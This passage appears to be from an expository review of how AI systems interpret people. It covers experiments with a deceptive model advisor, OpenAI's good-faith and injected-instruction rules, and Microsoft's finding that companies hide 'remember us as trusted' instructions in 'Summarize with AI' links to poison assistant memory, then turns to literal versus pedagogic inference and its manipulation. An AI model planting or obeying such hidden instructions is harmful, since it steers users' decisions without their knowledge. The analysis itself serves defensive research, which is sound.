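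GPT-5 played the advisor. It saw what the acting model saw, and the researchers also gave it the correct choice. It had secret instructions either to help or to mislead. A misleading advisor steered the model away from the best choice or towards the worst one. The acting model knew only that the suggestions came from an external advisor. Averaged over the six models, the success rates were:

| Task | Number of problems | No advice | Malicious advice | Helpful advice |
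|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 4 | 79% | 29% | 83% |
| Shopping | 10 | 68% | 22% | 92% |
| Coding | 10 | 67% | 41% | 98% |
| Average of the three | | 71% | 31% | 91% |

Malicious advice lowered the average success rate by 40.6 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. With a malicious advisor, models shopped about as well as if they had picked a listing at random.

The effect varied a lot between models and tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 went from solving 75% of the web problems to solving none, but its coding success rate fell only from 70% to 60%. It also gained the least from helpful advice, which made it slightly worse at shopping. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost the most to malicious advice, an average of 48 points, and Gemini 3.6 Flash lost the least, an average of 28.

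A model's skill at a task didn't predict how well it would resist bad advice. DeepSeek and Gemini both solved every web problem when working alone. With a malicious advisor, Gemini solved three quarters of them and DeepSeek only one quarter. Across the 18 combinations of model and task, the correlation between success alone and success under malicious advice was 0.28, which could easily be chance, but 18 is too few to rule out a fairly strong link.

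The problem sets were small, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Each web problem counts for 25 points, so Claude's 75-point drop on that task is a difference of three problems. The direction of the effect is much more certain, because malicious advice lowered the success rate in all 18 combinations. Robinson and colleagues also tested Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, where malicious advice lowered success by 20 points on average, though two of the six models did no worse.

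The models could usually tell good advice from bad when asked to. In a further experiment, each model rated the advised action before seeing its result, on a scale from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step towards it). Actions recommended by a malicious advisor averaged −0.47, and those recommended by a helpful advisor averaged 0.54. Every model rated the helpful advisor's actions higher. Gemini, which lost the least to bad advice, also distinguished the two most clearly.

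Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models fail because they trust the advisor naively, not because they can't evaluate the advice. The averages support this, but they don't show that a model would have judged each suggestion correctly. On the web task, good advice scored only 0.05, perhaps because all the sites looked dangerous. A model that refused every action with a score near zero would have rejected much of the good advice along with the bad.

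Robinson and colleagues warned the models that the advisor's recommendation might be manipulative and told them to follow it only if they believed it was correct. Under malicious advice, this warning raised the success rate by 18 points, less than half of the drop the advice had caused, and it made almost no difference to coding. With a helpful advisor, the same warning lowered the success rate by about 16 points because the models also ignored good suggestions. A program that tracked how valuable the advisor's suggestions seemed recovered more of the loss than the warning did.

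The researchers suggest that models may have learned this trust from training on human preferences, which can reward a model for pleasing the user, as in the GPT-4o episode. They did not test this explanation.

The malicious advisor in these experiments was another model, not the user, and it had the right answer, which few real deceivers would. Robinson and colleagues didn't measure whether a model defers even more to a user who lies than to an outside advisor. It might, because it takes its goal from the user and relies on them for information about their own life that it can't check.

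### Good faith as a rule

OpenAI tells its models to presume good faith. The first draft of its *Model Spec*, in May 2024, listed "Assume best intentions from the user or developer" as a default behaviour. In the October 2025 version, the corresponding section has "root" authority, so neither developers nor users can override it. When a request is ambiguous, the assistant should interpret it "helpfully and respectfully, assuming positive intent". It should also assume that the user wants roughly what an average, reasonable person would want and, without evidence to the contrary, weakly prefers things like kindness and truth.

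One reason to presume good faith is that suspicion would often be mistaken. Someone who types "legal insider trading" could be asking which trades company insiders may lawfully make, and OpenAI uses refusing this request as an example of a wrong response. OpenAI also appeals to intellectual freedom, arguing that assistants that avoid certain ideas could, at scale, shut some viewpoints out of public life. In March 2026, it added that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

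OpenAI knows that people can exploit a model's presumption of good faith. Its models should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but if a user claims to run a small shop and asks which methods to look out for, they should list some common ones without detailed instructions. A thief can get the same list by making the same claim. OpenAI calls this outcome "not ideal" but considers it impractical to withhold all knowledge that someone might misuse. It treats such cases as misuse by the user and can take action against their account.

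Whether presuming good faith does more good than harm depends on how many people lie and how much harm they do. Suppose that 2 out of every 100 people who claim to own a shop are thieves. All 100 send the same message, so the model can't help the 98 owners and refuse the 2 thieves. Answering does more good than harm unless each thief does over 49 times as much harm as each owner gets in benefit. That is unlikely for a list of common theft methods, which a thief could find elsewhere.

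For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, the expected harm of helping outweighs the benefit even if only one person in a million is lying. OpenAI's rules fit this reasoning, because they forbid detailed instructions for making such weapons whatever purpose the user gives. Lying about the purpose doesn't help if the model follows the rule, although people still use false claims to try to get models to break such rules.

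OpenAI also limits what users can change, whatever their intentions. An assistant should follow a developer's instructions over a user's when the two conflict. In one example from the 2024 draft, a developer sets up a mathematics tutor that gives hints but never full solutions. When a student tells it to ignore this rule and solve the problem, it should keep giving hints. The tutor doesn't need to decide whether the student is lazy or really stuck.

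The presumption of good faith doesn't extend to everything a model reads. Under the 2025 *Model Spec*, quoted text, attached files and web search results have no authority by default, and the assistant should treat any instructions in them as information. If a developer asks a model to classify a comment that advertises a cryptocurrency and includes a note to language models that it isn't spam, the model should still classify it as spam.

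Users sometimes do want an assistant to follow instructions that it finds. A programmer who asks for a new feature, for example, probably wants the assistant to follow the guidelines in a project file. OpenAI therefore asks the assistant to judge how much the user is likely to know about and control each source. An instruction file in the project's folder deserves more trust than a stray file among the user's downloads, and a random web page deserves none.

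These rules mainly concern instructions, and an assistant can refuse to follow a web page's instructions but still believe its claims. The malicious advisor in the experiments had no authority over the models and only made suggestions, yet the average success rate of GPT-5.6 Terra, the OpenAI model tested, fell from 69% to 23%. OpenAI acknowledges in the *Model Spec* that its models do not yet fully behave as the document intends.

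### Preferences planted for later

Many assistants now save facts about their users, such as a preferred writing style, and use them in later conversations. One misleading message can therefore keep steering an assistant after the conversation ends.

Security researchers at Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to use this feature for advertising. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. On these companies' sites, the request also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. A visitor might never notice the extra instruction, and the assistant would treat it as the visitor's own wish.

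In 60 days of email traffic, the researchers found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. The companies were real businesses, not criminal groups, and one sold security products. In the most aggressive requests, companies tried to save whole passages of marketing copy to the AI's memory. The researchers traced the practice to freely available tools that their makers promote as a way for websites to build a presence in AI memory.

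Microsoft gives the example of an imaginary finance chief who clicks such a button on a blog post. Weeks later, the finance chief asks the same assistant to compare cloud computing suppliers. The assistant strongly recommends the company behind the blog post, and the finance chief signs a contract worth millions without knowing why the assistant favored that company.

The researchers counted attempts but didn't report how many worked. They say success varied between assistants and over time, and that they could no longer reproduce several previously reported cases. So there is good evidence that companies are trying to plant preferences, but not that they have changed many people's purchases.

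These companies exploit the trust that an assistant places in its user. Because the button puts the instruction into the user's own message, a rule that gives web pages no authority doesn't automatically catch it. OpenAI partly anticipates this by asking assistants to look for passages in a user's message that probably came from someone else, especially if the user may not have noticed them, and to treat those passages as quotations. But plenty of people do want an assistant to remember a favourite source, and their requests can look much like the inserted instructions.

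A planted memory affects only one person's assistant, whereas false votes can change a model that many people share. But a planted memory can take effect as soon as the assistant saves it, and honest feedback from other users can't outweigh it. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that has learned to trust a website may also trust the site's comment section, where anyone can write. Most assistants let users view and delete saved memories, but someone who never noticed the planted instruction has little reason to look.

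## Is a literal reader safer when it misjudges an honest user?

A system can draw the wrong conclusion from an honest person if it misjudges how that person behaves. When someone keeps to the pavement out of habit, a pedagogic reader may treat the walk as a lesson about the grass. A literal reader may miss a lesson that someone is trying to teach and see only a person walking to work. Designers usually have to choose how a system will interpret people before they know who will use it. Milli and Dragan argued in 2019 that the literal reading is the safer choice. In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replied that it can leave an honest person unable to correct the system.

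### A ranking for every cooperative game

Milli and Dragan's argument applies to any game in which the human and the robot receive the same payoff, U, such as the value of the finished task or the accuracy of the robot's guess about the goal.

The analysis starts with a literal human. The literal reader is the *best response* to that human, meaning no other way of interpreting them would earn a higher payoff. The pedagogic human then adapts to the literal reader, and the pedagogic reader is the best response to the pedagogic human.

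The proof asks less of the human than of the robot. The pedagogic human only has to make an *improving response*, which means doing at least as well with the literal reader as the literal human does. People can be clumsy teachers, as long as their teaching doesn't make things worse. The four possible pairs then rank as follows:

U(pedagogic human, pedagogic reader)
≥ U(pedagogic human, literal reader)
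≥ U(literal human, literal reader)
≥ U(literal human, pedagogic reader)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. When the human is pedagogic, the pedagogic reader does at least as well as the literal reader because it is the best response to that human.
2. When the reader is literal, the pedagogic human does at least as well as the literal human because teaching is an improving response to that reader.
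3. When the human is literal, the literal reader does at least as well as the pedagogic reader because it is the best response to that human.

So reading a teacher literally is never worse than reading a non-teacher pedagogically. The same proof works when both sides reason more deeply about each other, provided the two levels compared are adjacent. Step 2 depends on the person and the system sharing a payoff, because a person with other aims could adapt to the literal reader in a way that makes the system do worse.

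The park gives an idea of the sizes involved. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed, and its penalty is the square of the probability it ends up giving to the wrong answer, so that confident mistakes cost the most. The average penalties are:

| | Literal reader | Pedagogic reader |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| Pedagogic human | 0.056 | 0 |

The two mismatched pairs score 0.056 and 0.250, in the order the theorem requires. But much of this difference comes from the human, because a person who is teaching is easier to understand. A designer can choose only the column of the table, not the human.

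For that choice, the theorem guarantees that the literal reader does at least as well as the pedagogic reader in the worst case, which for both is a literal human. It doesn't settle which reader is better on average. In the park, the pedagogic reader does 0.056 better than the literal reader with a person who is teaching and 0.083 worse with one who isn't, so it is better on average if more than 60% of people teach.

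### People who were told to teach

Milli and Dragan also tested the readers on real demonstrations, which Mark Ho and colleagues had collected for a study published in 2016. Sixty people recruited online moved around small grids of coloured tiles. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, and each point was worth two cents. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or lost the player 2 points per step, which makes eight possible reward functions.

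One group earned points only for their own moves. The researchers told the other group that a learner would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid, and that the learner's points would be added to their own. People in this second group more often visited several safe colours and walked in loops over safe tiles, presumably to show that the tiles were harmless.

Both readers started by treating all eight reward functions as equally likely, and each guessed the most probable one after the demonstration. The pedagogic reader modelled a teacher as someone who wants points but also values increasing a literal reader's belief in the true reward function. Milli and Dragan used the settings that Ho and colleagues had found best matched people's behaviour.

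As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic reader did significantly worse with people who were playing for themselves than the literal reader did with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the literal reader also guessed right slightly more often than the pedagogic reader when people were teaching. This difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the pedagogic reader is worse with teachers, but better evidence that it lacked its expected advantage. The pedagogic reader did outperform the literal reader with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so the problem was that real people taught differently from the model.

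Milli and Dragan suspected that some of the people told to teach weren't teaching. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who played for themselves, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those told to teach. When they simulated a population in which 70% of people taught and the rest acted literally, the pedagogic reader's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal reader's accuracy hardly changed.

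This explains at most part of the gap. At 90%, the pedagogic reader would still have beaten the literal one. Real people must therefore also have departed from the models in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify. They consider these unknown departures the stronger reason to prefer a literal reader.

They also tried a model in which each person switches between teaching and acting literally from one move to the next. The single mixture that best fit the whole group was half teaching and half literal, and the pedagogic reader was still 97% accurate with people simulated that way. When the simulation used a separate mixture fitted to each person, accuracy fell to 90%. Differences between people therefore reduced accuracy more than the average amount of literal behavior did.

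Even a mixture with 1% of one model and 99% of the other fitted people's moves far better than either model alone. This is probably because a model's score is the product of the probabilities it gives to all the observed moves, so one probability near zero can make the whole score very low. If one model gives a move a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one half, mixing in 1% of the second raises the probability to about 0.005.

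The obvious repair was to give the pedagogic reader this better-fitting mixture as its model of people. Its guesses became no more accurate.

### Predicting people and understanding them

A model that predicts people's behaviour well can still infer their goals poorly. Milli and Dragan prove this with an example of nine observations, retold here as a kitchen scene. A robot watches three people who want tea and six who want coffee. Two of the tea drinkers reach for the teapot and one fills the kettle. Two of the coffee drinkers fill the kettle and four reach for the grinder.

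Two models of these people agree about tea drinkers but disagree about coffee drinkers:

| | Teapot | Kettle | Grinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea drinkers, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Coffee drinkers, model A | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Coffee drinkers, model B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A predicts the behaviour better. It gives the nine observed actions a combined probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or about 0.0033, compared with (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵, or about 0.0008, for model B.

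Now suppose the robot has to work out what each person wants, starting from even odds. Under both models, the teapot proves that a person wants tea and the grinder proves that they want coffee, so only the three people who filled the kettle are in doubt. Model A gives each of them an even chance of wanting either drink, so it assigns a probability of (1/2)³, or 0.125, to all nine true goals together. Model B gives someone at the kettle a two-thirds chance of wanting coffee, so it assigns them (1/3) × (2/3)², or about 0.148. Model B is therefore better at inferring what people want, even though it is worse at predicting what they do.

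Milli and Dragan print the last exponent as 3 instead of 2. This would make model B's figure 8/81, which is less than 1/8, so the result would reverse. The 3 appears to be a slip, because their tables give 4/27.

The example depends on a faulty prior. Model A matches the observed behaviour exactly, but the robot starts with even odds although two thirds of these people want coffee. Model B's mistake about the kettle happens to offset this error. With the correct prior, model A would do better, by 0.148 to 0.128.

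Even when the prior is right, if two models are both imperfect, the one that better predicts what people do can be worse for inferring what they want. For example, one model could earn a high predictive score by accurately predicting which hand people use to fill the kettle, which is no evidence of the drink they want. Another model might fail to predict the hand but be slightly more accurate about the grinder, and so be more useful to the robot.

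Such cases are possible, but they needn't be common. In their Minecraft experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of eight models of the human, then tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants did worst when trained with near-optimal models, which had also predicted real players poorly, and best when trained with piKL models, which combine planning with imitation of human play. More realistic models of people produced better assistants in this comparison, though the assistants were tested only with simulated players.

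### When the person can't correct the robot

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac don't dispute Milli and Dragan's proof. They argue that designers should also care about how much control a person has over the result, and that a pedagogic reader gives people more control.

They illustrate this with the block-building example. The first shape needs two more blocks at the side of a small stack, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The pair gains one point for each correct block and loses one for each wrong block.

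Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot starts with a belief of only b = 0.25 in it. The person puts a block at the side. A perfectly rational literal human would always do this for the first shape, and would do it half the time for the second. A literal reader's new belief in the first shape is therefore

(0.25 × 1) / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × ½) = 0.4

At b = 0.25, the cap 2b / (1 + b) is 0.4. Because this is below one half, the robot completes the second shape, and the person has no other move that would prevent it.

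The cap also has a more general form. Suppose one goal has k equally good moves, and the rival goal has m equally good moves that include all of those k. After seeing one of the shared moves, a literal reader's belief in the first goal can rise no higher than

m × b / (m × b + k × (1 − b))

In the blocks example, k = 1 and m = 2. If the rival goal had ten good moves instead of two, the cap at b = 0.25 would be about 0.77, and the person could correct the robot. The trap therefore occurs only when the prior is misleading and the rival goal has few other good moves.

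The pedagogic reader avoids this by working out what a teacher would do with a literal reader that occasionally makes mistakes. If the teacher puts a block on top, the literal reader is certain that the person wants the second shape. If the teacher puts it at the side, the literal reader is only 60% sure, so it errs more often. A teacher who wants the second shape will therefore put the block on top, so the pedagogic reader takes a block at the side as a signal for the first shape.

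The payoffs show how strong these preferences are. With b = 0.25 and the imagined reader's reliability set at β = 1, the two moves earn a teacher this many points on average:

| What the teacher wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| First shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Second shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

The more rational the pedagogic reader takes the person to be, the closer its belief in the first shape comes to certainty after a block at the side. This holds for any starting belief above zero. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore call the pedagogic reader corrigible, meaning that the person can lead it to the right goal.

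How rational the person must be depends heavily on how reliable the imagined literal reader is. With the settings above, where the literal reader's β is 1, the pedagogic reader's belief in the first shape passes one half when the person's own β is about 1.65, and reaches roughly 85% when it is 5. The signal relies on the literal reader making mistakes. If the literal reader's β is set to 10 instead, it errs so rarely that a teacher who wants the second shape gains almost nothing by choosing the top, and the person's β must be about 30 before the belief passes one half. The designer can choose the literal reader's β, but not whether real people respond to such small advantages.

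### Both results in the same game

The two papers can be compared by applying Milli and Dragan's ranking to the blocks. Suppose the robot's prior is accurate, so a quarter of people want the first shape, and everyone is perfectly rational. The pairs then complete the right shape this often:

| | Literal reader | Pedagogic reader |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 75% | 62.5% |
| Pedagogic human | 75% | 100% |

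The theorem holds, since the mismatched pairs succeed 75% and 62.5% of the time. The literal reader also has the better worst case, but it achieves this by always building the second shape, so it fails everyone who wants the first.

The pedagogic reader always gives the first shape to people who want it. It gives the wrong shape to half of the literal people who want the second, because they happen to start by putting their block at the side. They could have got the right shape by putting the block on top, whereas nobody can get the first shape from the literal reader.

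On average, the pedagogic reader does better here if more than a third of people teach, whereas in the park the threshold is 60%. So a designer who knew exactly how many users were teaching would still need to consider the task before choosing a reader.

Milli and Dragan's ranking covers every game with a shared payoff and allows for clumsy teachers, but it doesn't show how large the differences are. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove a much stronger result for a narrower set of games. Each goal must have its own signal that doesn't lower the payoff, which rules out the stationery example, where signalling lowers it slightly. The person must also know the robot's starting belief and be almost perfectly rational.

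The robot must also count the person's options correctly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac treat all placements at the side as one action, because the person doesn't care which way the shape faces. If the robot counted the four sides of the stack separately, the literal reader's belief in the first shape would reach only 0.29 after a side block, not 0.4. They also leave out odd moves, such as starting a new pile some distance away. They suggest that a robot that saw such a move would usually lose confidence and do nothing.

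Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say that the pedagogic reader responds better to people's cues whether or not its model of them is accurate. The blocks example supports this in one sense, because the robot changes course when the person puts a block at the side. But people benefit only if they send the cue they intend. The paper's evidence is proofs and calculations on this one game, with no human participants, so it can't show how often people would do that.

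Milli and Dragan suggest instead building robots that are easier for people to teach. They think a simple robot may be easier to teach, even if a more sophisticated one would do better with a perfect teacher. This is plausible for tasks in which people can see how their actions change the robot's behaviour. It wouldn't help with the blocks, where nothing the person does can get the first shape from the literal reader.

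### How accurate must the model be?

Both arguments depend on the assumption that a literal reader understands people who aren't teaching. But these people can still be short-sighted, overconfident or bad at the task. The noisily rational model covers none of these, so a literal reader may be safer than a pedagogic one and still be badly wrong.

*Human irrationality* (2021) compared the harm done by people's irrationality with the harm done by ignoring it. In simulations on random decision problems and a driving task, a robot with a correct model of its human's irrationality could still infer rewards fairly well. A robot that assumed a noisily rational human did much worse, and the loss from this wrong assumption was far larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small nearby reward because they haven't noticed a larger one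 further away. A robot that assumes they are noisily rational wrongly infers that they don't value the distant reward much more.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) showed in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, small errors in the model of the human can cause large errors in the inferred reward. For any set of recorded demonstrations of a task with a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a wheel, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose demonstrations lead to a badly mistaken reward. This person differs from the model only at the exact actions in the recording, for example at a turn of 31.2 degrees but not at one of 31.3.

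Hong and colleagues think that such people are unlikely to exist. They go on to prove a more hopeful result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of the human

The number c reflects how sharply behaviour distinguishes one reward from another. Halving the model's error halves the upper limit on the reward's average error. The main condition is roughly that, as a reward changes steadily in one direction, an action that has started to become less likely doesn't become more likely again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

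Their experiments were consistent with the hopeful result. In small grid worlds and the game Lunar Lander, they simulated people who were short-sighted, misunderstood how the world worked or were still learning the task. Small errors in the robot's model of these people led to small errors in the reward it inferred.

They then collected Lunar Lander games from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate these players and used it in place of a human player. As they shifted the robot's model of the player from a near-perfect pilot towards this network, the robot's estimate of where the player wanted to land steadily improved. This is encouraging, but the robot had to infer only one number, and a network trained on ten people behaves more uniformly than ten real users would.

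This is consistent with the kitchen example because Hong and colleagues' formula only limits the size of the error, which can increase while staying under that limit. Their experiments suggest that better models usually help, though the kitchen example shows that they don't always.

### What a literal reader can tolerate

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out exactly which mistaken assumptions about people are harmless for a literal reader with unlimited data. A reader that assumes people are noisily rational will infer a reward with the correct optimal behaviour if every action has some chance of happening and the person's most likely actions are always the best ones. The person's mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. If the reader instead assumes people are perfect, any departure from its model can mislead it.

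The noisily rational reader must get much more right if it also has to rank the inferior options correctly, as it might when the best one is unavailable. It can then be wrong only about β, the person's reliability.

Teachers can violate even the weaker condition. When the person in the stationery example makes one of each item despite slightly preferring staples, a literal reader wrongly concludes that the person values both equally. But the mistake does no harm, because it leads the robot to do what the person intended. Because the teacher has taken the misunderstanding into account, Milli and Dragan's theorem can favour a literal reader even when it misunderstands the teacher.

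Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a bleaker conclusion. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. They proved that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward can rule out errors close to 1, however small its mistake about people's behaviour.

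If a person barely prefers one option to another, a tiny error in modelling their behaviour could reverse the robot's conclusion about which they prefer. For example, someone with β = 1 who values tea 0.001 more than coffee will choose tea 50.025% of the time, while someone with the opposite preference will choose it 49.975% of the time.

How much this matters depends on the measure. Skalse and Abate's scale doesn't account for how strong a preference is, so confusing these two people counts as a complete failure, even though neither would much mind the wrong drink. Hong and colleagues measured the distance between the numbers that define each reward, and by that measure the same confusion would look trivial. Skalse and Abate object that this is also misleading, because a robot that maximizes the inferred reward will do the opposite of what the person wants, however small the numbers are.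 They acknowledge that their measure is demanding and that a different one might allow weaker guarantees.

They also criticise two of Hong and colleagues' assumptions. One is that a single reward fits the data best, but usually many fit equally well. The other is the condition on how actions become more or less likely. Hong and colleagues did not establish how often this condition holds in practice.

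A small mistake about people's patience can also cause a large error. Suppose a reward one step from now is worth 0.9 times as much as the same reward today, and a rule adds 90 points for entering a room and subtracts 100 for leaving it one step later. The two amounts cancel because 0.9 × 100 is 90, so the rule has no effect on behaviour. But if the true rate is 0.91, the person loses one point overall by entering the room. With larger sums, the same slight difference could outweigh everything else they care about. A reader that assumes the wrong rate can therefore include such a rule in its inferred reward without detecting a problem.

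Skalse and Abate proved that any error in this rate, however small, is unsafe for the usual models and for almost any sensible alternative. The same is true of errors about how actions affect the world. But Hong and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the damage from a mistaken rate stays in proportion to the error. The results differ partly because Skalse and Abate consider the worst possible reward, while Hong and colleagues consider the kind they expect to encounter. Skalse and Abate note that designers may be able to avoid some of the worst cases by restricting the rewards a system considers, but the true reward must be among those left.

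Pedagogic readers have another weakness, because their inferences also depend on what the teacher believes about them. Wang, Wang and Shafto (2020), in *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference*, studied a teacher and a learner who adjust to each other after every example. In most simulations, the pair reached the right answer faster than ordinary Bayesian learning did. The researchers then made the teacher slightly wrong about the learner's starting beliefs.

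An ordinary Bayesian learner with a correct model eventually finds the truth from any starting belief that doesn't rule it out. The cooperative learner sometimes failed to find it, even after the teacher had finished. The failure rate rose roughly in proportion to the teacher's mistake. Wang and colleagues conjecture that this rate is at most the size of the mistake divided by the teacher's estimate of the probability the learner initially gave to the truth. If that estimate is one third, a mistake of 0.05 would cause failure at most 15% of the time.

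They also gave the teacher and learner slightly different models of how examples relate to the truth. The success rate again changed without sudden jumps, but it fell slowly for some differences and quickly for others. These simulations, which had only three or four possible answers, suggest that a pedagogic reader can tolerate small misunderstandings with an honest teacher, but that more lessons from the same teacher may not correct them.

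## Does literal interpretation stop a deliberate manipulator?

Milli and Dragan's proof of their ranking depends on the person and the robot sharing a payoff, U, because one step assumes that a person who adapts to a literal reader doesn't lower U. If a manipulator gains whatever the system loses, the manipulator's payoff is −U and that inequality reverses. The literal reader then does no better, and possibly worse, with a person who has adapted to it than with one who hasn't.

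The rest of the proof still holds, but it shows only that each reader is the best response to the kind of person it assumes it is dealing with, and neither assumes a manipulator. The theorem therefore doesn't establish which reader is harder to fool.

### A manipulator in the park

The park example gives some idea of how much literal reading helps, although Milli and Dragan did not include a manipulator and the following figures are not theirs. Suppose the robot again starts with even odds that grass is allowed, and assumes that people take an unintended route on 1% of walks. If grass is forbidden, both the literal and the pedagogic reader expect people to keep to the pavement 99% of the time. If grass is allowed, the literal reader expects people to take each route half the time, while the pedagogic reader expects them to take the grass 99% of the time.

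One manipulator knows that grass is allowed and wants the robot to keep off it, so this person walks on the pavement. After a single walk, the pedagogic reader puts the chance that grass is allowed at

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99) = 1%

The literal reader's estimate falls only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.99), or about 34%. Each further walk roughly halves the odds, so the manipulator needs seven walks to bring the estimate down to 1%.

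Another manipulator knows that grass is forbidden but wants the robot to walk on it, so he crosses the grass once. The pedagogic reader is then 99% sure that grass is allowed, and the literal reader is 98% sure (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.01)).

A model that interprets behavior literally drops most of the inferences it would otherwise draw from what a person did *not* do. But it barely discounts an overt false signal, because when an honest person walks on the grass, that is good evidence of their preferences whether the model reads it literally or as teaching.

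The seven walks also matter only if the robot must be nearly certain before it acts. A robot that acts on the likelier answer would avoid the grass after one pavement walk under either reading, since even a literal reader would then put the chance that grass is allowed at 34%. If the robot had started out 90% sure that grass was allowed, the manipulator would need four walks to change a literal reader's mind and one to change a pedagogic reader's.

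Literal reading even prolongs the overt lie. When grass is forbidden, honest people keep to the pavement, but each of their walks only halves the literal reader's odds that grass is allowed. After one false walk on the grass, the literal reader needs six honest pavement walks to think again that grass is probably forbidden. The pedagogic reader returns to even odds after one honest walk and is 99% sure after two. So in the park example, literal reading protects best against the lie that makes the robot take a needless detour, but it prolongs the lie that leads the robot to damage someone's lawn.

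### When the pedagogic reader is harder to fool

In other tasks, the pedagogic reader is more cautious than the literal one. Suppose a robot is helping someone pack and doesn't know whether the trip is to the beach or a ski resort. Beachgoers reach first for sunglasses 60% of the time and for a swimsuit 40%. Skiers reach first for sunglasses 30% of the time and for gloves 70%. A prankster who is going skiing wants the robot to pack for the beach. A swimsuit would convince either reader at once, but the prankster doesn't have one, so he picks up sunglasses.

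Starting from even odds, a literal reader puts the chance of a beach trip at 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or 67%. The pedagogic reader expects a teacher who follows the softer of Milli and Dragan's two rules, picking each item in proportion to how strongly it would convince a literal reader of the truth. For a beach trip, sunglasses would make the literal reader 2/3 sure of the truth and a swimsuit would make them certain, so the teacher picks sunglasses 40% of the time. For skiing, the figures are 1/3 and 1, so the teacher picks sunglasses 25% of the time. The pedagogic reader therefore puts the chance of a beach trip at 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.25), or 62%.

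If the prankster repeated the trick and the robot treated each choice as independent evidence, the literal reader would be 99% sure of the beach after seven choices, and the pedagogic reader after ten. Adding another layer of reasoning about teaching lowers the estimated probability of the beach after one choice to 58%, whereas in the park each added layer made the pavement walk stronger evidence.

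The two cases differ in whether an honest teacher had a better signal available. Someone teaching the robot that grass is forbidden has no better signal than the pavement, so a pedagogic reader treats the pavement as evidence of that rule. It discounts sunglasses as evidence of a beach trip because an honest teacher could have chosen a better signal. A designer can't tell whether a literal or a pedagogic reader is harder to manipulate without looking at the signals available in the task.

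Votes on a chatbot's answers are overt signals, and ordinary preference training already interprets them literally, since the Bradley–Terry formula treats a vote as a noisy choice of the better answer and not as a lesson. False votes still changed the models in the poisoning experiments. The attackers voted for what they wanted, so there were few inferences from what they left out for literal interpretation to remove.

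### A limit on belief works in both directions

The limit that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac found in the block-building game looks more like a defence, because it can stop a sceptical literal reader from building the first shape in response to a block placed at the side. A saboteur who wants the first shape built against the owner's wishes will then fail, but so will an owner who wants that shape, because both make the same move and the robot responds to it in the same way.

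The pedagogic reader has no such limit. That is an advantage in that game because the person leading is the one the robot should serve. In a shared workplace, anyone who could reach the blocks would have the same power over the robot.

The limit is also a weak defence against a determined saboteur. It applies only to a single move. Each independent signal of the same kind doubles the literal reader's odds, so in a longer version of the earlier example, a second signal would raise the belief from 0.4 to 0.57. The limit also doesn't apply to a block on top, so it does nothing to stop a saboteur who prefers the second shape.

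### What "literal" means for a language model

Speakers and writers mostly choose their words for an audience, so few of them are literal in the way that a person crossing the park without a thought for the robot can be. A model that learns from human conversation therefore learns from people who expected listeners to fill in the gaps.

Strong models do fill in details that instructions leave out. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) asked three of them to build block structures from written instructions. Some instructions omitted a colour or a height, as in "build a yellow stack to the right of the green one", where the natural guess is that the yellow stack should be the same height as the previous one. When such guesses were always right for a speaker, GPT-5.1 made them 98% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.8%, without any examples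 to learn from.

The guess was right for only 4 of a second speaker's 12 incomplete instructions. The models saw the intended structure after every attempt, so a good builder would learn to rely on what this speaker said, but not to infer anything from what they left out. GPT-5.1 and Gemini became less confident and more often made a different guess, but Claude hardly changed.

The researchers then let the models ask questions. Models gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one and lost 5 for each question. With the second speaker, the natural guess would lose 3.3 points on average, while asking would gain 5. With the first speaker, guessing would gain 10. GPT-5.1 almost never asked either speaker a question. Gemini asked the second speaker 12 questions on average and the first 11.75, while Claude asked them 9.5 and 8.5. So the models inferred unstated meaning by default,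 and evidence that a speaker's omissions were unreliable did little to make them act more literally with that speaker.

*Implicature in Interaction* (2025), a paper on meaning that people imply without stating, notes that some leading models come close to human performance on selected tests, while smaller or open-source models often fall back on the literal meaning.

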